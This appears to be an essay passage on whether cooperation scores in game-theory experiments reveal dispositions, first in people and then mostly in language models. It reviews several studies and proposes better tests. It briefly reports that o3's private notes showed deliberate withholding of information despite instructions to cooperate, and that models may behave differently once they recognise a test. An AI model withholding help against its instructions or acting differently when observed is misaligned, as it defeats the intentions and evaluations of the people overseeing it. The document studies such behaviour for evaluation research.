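In *Hive Mind*, Jones argues that a country's average test score matters more for its prosperity than a person's own score does for their income. Cooperation is one of his reasons. Business partners, politicians and colleagues often face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a country where more people keep profitable agreements should have better companies and government. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues add that teams with higher average IQs usually perform better, although each member is tempted to leave the work to others.

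Part of the argument depends on estimates of average IQ for each country, and these are unreliable. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published the first version of the best-known collection in 2002. They had test results for 81 countries and guessed the averages of 104 others from neighbouring countries. Many of the results came from small groups that did not represent the population, and researchers had used different tests in different decades. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and arrived at about 82.

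A difference of that size could come largely from which studies a reviewer includes. Even with good samples, a comparison can mislead if people in one country have had much more practice with printed puzzles and timed tests. International school tests have better samples, but they measure what schools teach as well as how well people reason. Average scores have also risen greatly in many countries as schooling and living conditions improved. Prosperity can therefore raise test scores, and a correlation between the two does not show which came first.

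Even with better data, it would remain uncertain whether results from pairs of players apply to nations. The students at George Mason all played by the same rules for the same money. Countries differ in their courts, police and schools, which affect both what people gain by cooperating and what they expect of each other. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as it may when petrol stations keep prices high. Cognitive ability might also help an official and a company keep exchanging bribes for contracts.

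Researchers could build on the Italian experiments to better test whether ability contributes to a regional gap in cooperation. They could give people in several regions a full reasoning test, have them play an indefinitely repeated game, and randomly vary whether they know where their partners live. If people with equal scores still cooperated less in one region, a difference in average ability could not explain that part of the gap. If the gap disappeared among people with equal scores, schooling might still be the cause, because good schools can both raise test scores and teach children to expect cooperation from strangers.

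## What cooperation scores of AI systems show about their dispositions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can play the same games as people. The experimenter describes the payoffs and any earlier rounds in a written prompt, and the model replies with a choice. A high cooperation rate then invites this argument:

- The model cooperates often in a repeated game.
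- Players who cooperate often in such games value what happens to others.
- The model therefore has a cooperative disposition.

The experiments with people undermine the claim that frequent cooperators care what happens to others. The high scorers at Warwick learned to cooperate at δ = 0.75, but most who played at δ = 0.5 seem to have ended up defecting. A purely selfish player could also defect at δ = 0.5 and get a perfect cooperation score at δ = 0.75.

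Inferring ill will from a low cooperation score is equally risky. In Warwick's groups with low cognitive test scores, for example, some people always defected, which was a poor strategy even for a selfish player.

Cooperation is better evidence of concern for others when it lowers the player's own payoff, as in a one-shot game or a known last round. Even then, the player may have misunderstood the game or be following a rule that usually works.

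### Two invented models

Suppose experimenters test two models with the Warwick payoffs and get these scores.

| | Repeated game, δ = 0.75 | One-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% |

An experimenter who ran only the repeated game would call A the more cooperative model, but averaging the two games would put B ahead, by 60 per cent to 50.

Model A can't be following a fixed habit of cooperating, because it would then have cooperated in the one-shot game too. If A understood the game, it can't care strongly about its partner either. A player who values the partner's points at more than about half its own should cooperate in this one-shot game whatever it expects the partner to do. A could still be selfish, or it could care mildly about its partner but be pessimistic about whether the partner will cooperate. For example, if A expects half its partners to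 cooperate, cooperating lowers its own score by 7.5 points on average and raises the partner's by 30.5. A player who values each of the partner's points at a fifth of its own would then defect.

Model B can't be a skilled selfish player, because such a player would almost never cooperate in the one-shot game. Its scores don't fit a skilled, kind player well either. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff less in the repeated game, and often raises it, so a kind player who understood both games should usually cooperate more in the repeated one. A player kind enough to cooperate regardless of its own payoff should cooperate close to 100 per cent of the time in both.

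If B is kind, something must be interfering with its cooperation. It may intend to cooperate every time but make the wrong choice in 40 per cent of cases. Or it may be confused and choose almost at random, or follow a habit from training, such as cooperating whenever the prompt resembles a familiar story about trust. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

### Changing the chance of another round

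Two real models differed in much the same way in a set of tournaments. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten simple strategies, including Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger. The prompt gave the payoffs, the chance that the game would end after each round and the goal of maximising the total score.

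| Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| δ = 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| δ = 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. Against Grim Trigger, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating earns at least as much only if δ is at least 0.5. Below this threshold, Gemini's cooperation fell sharply, as a skilled selfish player's would, while GPT-4o-mini's increased. The models cooperated almost equally at δ = 0.9, so testing them only at that value would not have revealed this difference.

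GPT-4o-mini's cooperation score of 96 per cent is weak evidence of kindness because the prompt told it to maximise its own score. It may have cooperated because it misjudged the game, or because a habit of cooperating outweighed the instruction.

The two models also met different partners, because strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of a tournament. At δ = 0.25, GPT-4o-mini was eliminated after two of the five phases, while Gemini came to fill most of the places and mainly played itself. This difference matters less because games at δ = 0.25 lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so most choices were opening moves, which can't be reactions to what the partner did. A more serious weakness is that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

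Other researchers have found models that hardly respond to the continuation probability, δ. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), language models cooperated at high rates that barely changed with δ or with the reward for cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found the same when they compared δ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma.

That range is too narrow to show that the models were following a habit. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues used (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 otherwise), cooperation can be an equilibrium at any δ of 0.5 or more. Grim Trigger earns more than Always Defect when at least about 43 per cent of partners also use it at δ = 0.7, or about 11 per cent at δ = 0.9. A skilled player who expected half its partners to cooperate conditionally would therefore cooperate at all three values.

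*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) provides a clearer sign that models cooperate out of habit. Three models, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen, cooperated in nearly every round, whether they kept the same partner or the experimenters shuffled the partners. People cooperated more with a fixed partner, who could reward or punish them later, but the models as a group cooperated slightly less.

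### One-shot games and reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four of them with similar models that answer directly. Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 100 times and divided money in a dictator game. Arrows in the table point from the direct model to the reasoning model.

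| Models | Cooperated, out of 100 | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 → 0 | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 41% → 32% |

This looks like the finding that people who reason better defect more in one-shot games. Li and Shirado describe the models' behavior as calculated greed. But reasoning made almost no difference to Claude's cooperation, so it doesn't always lead to defection. The paired models may also differ in more than reasoning, since OpenAI trained o1 separately from GPT-4o.

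Li and Shirado avoided that problem by asking GPT-4o itself to work through more steps in a public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent with no extra steps to 33 per cent with fifteen. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Extra steps can therefore introduce a selfish goal as well as improve the analysis.

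DeepSeek-V3's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that cooperation measures generosity. It gave away almost half its money in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. It may have predicted that its partners would defect. It may also have reproduced a familiar answer to each problem, since many textbooks recommend defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and an even split is the obvious fair division.

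Two groups have since tested newer models in one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the six, including two that did not use built-in reasoning, defected nearly every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same for eight recent models, again except GPT-4o. The finding that recent models defect in one-shot games is well supported, but it no longer distinguishes reasoning models from other models.

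Neither Tewolde and colleagues' results nor Li and Shirado's show that newer models are more selfish. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following instructions. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in their prisoner's dilemma and 95 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's. The different prompts may explain the gap.

The models that defected in one-shot games often cooperated when Tewolde and colleagues repeated the games at δ = 0.8. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59. It reached 0.80 when the models could instead agree to binding payments that depended on their choices. The models most often justified cooperating by citing their own points or equilibrium reasoning. These models, which were instructed to be selfish, fit the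 profile of model A.

Changing what models are told about their partner can have an even larger effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the experimenters told each of nine models how similar its partner was to itself. Six of them always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They could have been favouring their own kind, but a selfish player might do the same. If the partner is certain to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation earns more.

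### The last of ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included that number. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

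Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds, and its rate stayed above 54 per cent through round nine before falling to zero in round ten. A skilled selfish player would treat a cooperative partner the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds for people in similar games.

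Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as an end in itself, and its written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He accepts that it may not have applied backward induction. His figures support a simple alternative, that Opus 4.6 usually repeated its partner's previous move and ignored the approaching end. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after the partner had defected. If 59 per cent of its partners cooperated in round nine, a player following this pattern would cooperate in about 57 per cent of last rounds. A figure near 59 per cent is plausible because Affonso tested Opus 4.6 only against fixed strategies, some of which always defect.

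Steady concern for the partner's points explains this pattern poorly. In the basic version of the game, which has the same payoffs as the tournaments, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4. A player who cares enough to cooperate with cooperators in the last round should therefore cooperate with defectors in that round too. In earlier rounds, a kind player might still punish a defector to restore cooperation, so testing this explanation requires response rates for the last round alone, and Affonso's published rates combine all rounds.

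The models' scores, which range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, are also not strictly comparable, because the models played against different partners. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models as well as fixed strategies, while the nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once each per game. This difference can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, because the model cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after a partner had cooperated. But it may explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper and more advanced models, which Affonso links to capability.

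### Poor play behind low and high scores

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a model that fails to cooperate in a game like the prisoner's dilemma may be bad at coordination or may be calculating its own gain. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate inability from unwillingness by removing the conflict of interest.

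Yadav and colleagues had ten copies of the same model work on tasks for 20 rounds. Each copy held information that others needed and could send it without penalty. The prompt told all the copies to maximise the group's revenue and cooperate. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information, so the models mainly had to decide whether to send it. The researchers took the result as a measure of cooperation. In another version, which measured competence, software answered every request, and the models only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed with perfect play.

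| Model | No help from software | Software asks (cooperation) | Software answers (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly without help, but for different reasons. Gemini usually shared what it had but was poor at asking for information and submitting tasks. o3 could do those things well but often didn't share. Yadav and colleagues found that o3's private notes contained explicit decisions to withhold information, and that a small bonus for sharing improved the results of models with this problem. An observer who looked only at the results without help might have called both Gemini and o3 uncooperative.

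The figures for o3-mini suggest that the cooperation measure, too, reflects more than willingness to share. When the copies made their own requests, they answered 95 per cent of the requests and reached half the maximum output, but output fell to 17 per cent when software made the requests. A steady unwillingness to share can't explain both results. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many requests badly.

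Poor reasoning can also raise a cooperation score. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4.

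In one round, Llama contributed everything, partly on the stated grounds that this would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. But the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the members, so in a group of seven each token returned only 0.23 to the player who gave it. Llama's other stated reason was to influence how others rewarded and punished it, which could make contributing worthwhile. The contribution might thus have come from a bad calculation, a sensible strategy or concern for the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against taking such behaviour as evidence of moral reasoning.

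Beliefs about the partner also affect cooperation scores. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When one sentence was added to the prompt saying that the other player could make mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round three. People also forgive more when they know that some defections are accidents. Without the added sentence, GPT-4's score would have made it look vindictive.

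GPT-4's unforgiving play isn't typical of language models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama-3 cooperated markedly more than people over 100 rounds against random opponents. Tewolde and colleagues describe the models in that experiment as especially forgiving.

### Limits of the comparison with people

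A student who cooperates in a one-shot game gives up money they could have spent, while a model gives up points that matter only because the prompt mentions them. So when DeepSeek-V3 gives away half its money in a dictator game, the choice is weaker evidence of generosity than the same choice by a person.

Models are also trained on text about these games. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that a model may reproduce published findings from its training data, and that researchers can't tell from its choices alone whether it is doing so. Because of this concern, Li and Shirado did not tell models that their public goods game was repeated, only that future interactions were uncertain.

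Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that memorised results were of little use in their tournaments, where matches ended at random and some opponents were other language models. A model could still have learned the general lesson that cooperation is worthwhile when many rounds are likely to remain. That lesson may be enough to play well, so good play is weak evidence of either fresh reasoning or good will.

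A model can recognise a game from its payoffs even when the choices have neutral labels such as "J" and "F". If it recognises a test, it may behave as it has learned to behave in tests, and differently when it negotiates a real contract. Students also know that they are in an experiment, but most have read far less research on how participants behave in it than a model may have seen in training.

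Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter cooperation scores. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that prompt instructions heavily influence how models play. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's ten-round games and almost never in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. The shorter game may explain the difference, but so may Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to the model to maximise its own points, which doesn't appear in Affonso's sample prompt.

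The interpretation of a cooperation score also depends on what the prompt omits. In an experiment reported in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of choices through round 15, which was the last. The prompts had not mentioned a last round, so a selfish player could have cooperated to benefit in later rounds. If the models had known that round 15 was the last, their cooperation would have been a striking departure from selfish play.

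Memory may affect models differently from people. In the experiments described earlier, a distracting memory task made it harder for people to use a cooperative strategy. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80, and concludes that seeing more of them reduces cooperation. A model's low score in a long game may therefore have a different cause from a person's.

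The most important difference between people and models is that developers can train a model's reasoning and its preferences separately. Among people, ability and kindness are only weakly related, and nobody sets either. A company can make a model better at mathematics and also train it to be accommodating, competitive or obedient. In Affonso's study, cooperation rates fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes these changes to training, although he can't tell from his data which part of it was responsible. The link between ability and cooperation in people is therefore little help in predicting how the next model will play.

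Finally, 100 runs of one model can measure its behaviour under one prompt precisely, but unlike a sample of 100 people, they contain no variation between individuals. Researchers who want to know how reasoning affects models in general have to compare many models, but companies often change several things at once between one model and the next, which makes the effect of reasoning hard to isolate.

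### Predicting behaviour without knowing the motive

Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do may not care why it cooperates. For example, a company that uses a model to deal with the same suppliers every month needs to know whether the model will keep agreements. If the model has cooperated in 90 per cent of similar dealings, that record may be more useful than a theory about its motives. People often treat each other this way. A shopkeeper who is honest to get repeat business, for instance, is still a good person to buy from.

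Some evidence supports this view. Kumar and colleagues (2026), cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), report that models' cooperative profiles predict how well teams of them perform in scientific work. Anthropic's four more advanced models also had very similar scores in Affonso's tests, between 69 and 71.5 per cent.

The argument is strongest when the model, the prompt and the incentives all stay the same. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in about 88 per cent of choices in two of the tournaments with random endings, but in only 50 per cent in Affonso's games, which had different partners and a known end. A company that replaced it with GPT-5 Mini would have a model that cooperated 6 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Defection would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is nearly double, though Affonso writes that the newer model would defect 33 times more often.

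Knowing an AI system's motives becomes useful for predicting its behavior when conditions change. Gemini 3 Pro's good record over nine rounds is weak evidence of how it will act in the tenth and final round, when defection can no longer be punished. A supplier faces the same uncertainty about a buyer when their contract is about to end. A high cooperation score also doesn't measure harm to people outside the game, such as the customers of sellers who cooperate to keep prices high.

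### Tests that can separate the explanations

Experimenters can test a model for a cooperative disposition without looking inside it, but they have to observe it where cooperating lowers its own payoff. The table gives the expected choices of three types of player. The kind player cares enough about the partner to accept the lower payoff and expects the partner to cooperate.

| Test | Skilled and selfish | Skilled and kind | Habit of cooperating |
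|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Repeated game with δ too low for cooperation to pay | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Known last round, after the partner has cooperated | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| One-shot game in which the partner's points benefit nobody | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Payoffs changed so that the usual cooperative choice hurts both players | Avoids it | Avoids it | Still chooses it |

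One-shot games, low values of δ and last rounds can all expose selfish play, but a kind player and a habitual cooperator make the same choices in them. To tell these two apart, the experimenter has to change who benefits from cooperation. If model B still cooperates 60 per cent of the time when the prompt explains that the partner is a simple program and that the partner's points go to nobody, kindness can't explain that cooperation.

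The repeated and one-shot games need the same payoffs, wording and stated goal, or a difference in their results will be hard to interpret. Running each game with and without an instruction to maximise points would show how much of the result comes from following that instruction. The values of δ should lie on both sides of the threshold at which cooperation begins to benefit players. With the payoffs in the tournaments, for example, 0.25 and 0.75 would be more informative than 0.7 and 0.9. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses another comparison from the human experiments, between games that end at random and games of the same expected length that have a fixed ending.

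To test whether a model defects because the game is about to end, an experimenter can compare how often it cooperates in the last round and in earlier rounds, counting only rounds that follow cooperation by its partner. Opus 4.6 cooperates in 93 per cent of such cases over all rounds. If its rate in round ten was the same, the approaching end did not affect its choices. If the rate was much lower, some of the defection reflected in its overall cooperation rate of 57 per cent was a response to the game ending.

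Experimenters can detect mistakes in carrying out a strategy by having a model choose one in advance, as the Purdue students did, and comparing that choice with how the model plays round by round. If it chooses Tit-for-Tat but often fails to copy its partner's last move, its low score comes partly from poor execution. Experimenters could also include the chosen strategy in every prompt while leaving the model free to depart from it, which would rule out forgetting as the reason for any departure.

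Asking the model what it expects its partner to do would help tell selfishness from pessimism in cases like model A, where both lead to the same choice. A better check is to let the partner move first, as in the truck drivers' experiment. If a model sees its partner cooperate in a one-shot game and then defects, an expectation that the partner would defect can't explain its choice.

These tests are easier to run on models than on people. Students remember a one-shot game when they play the next one, so the order of the games in Castellón was a problem. A model that starts each game with an empty history can play both games in either order, thousands of times, with only one sentence of the prompt changed.
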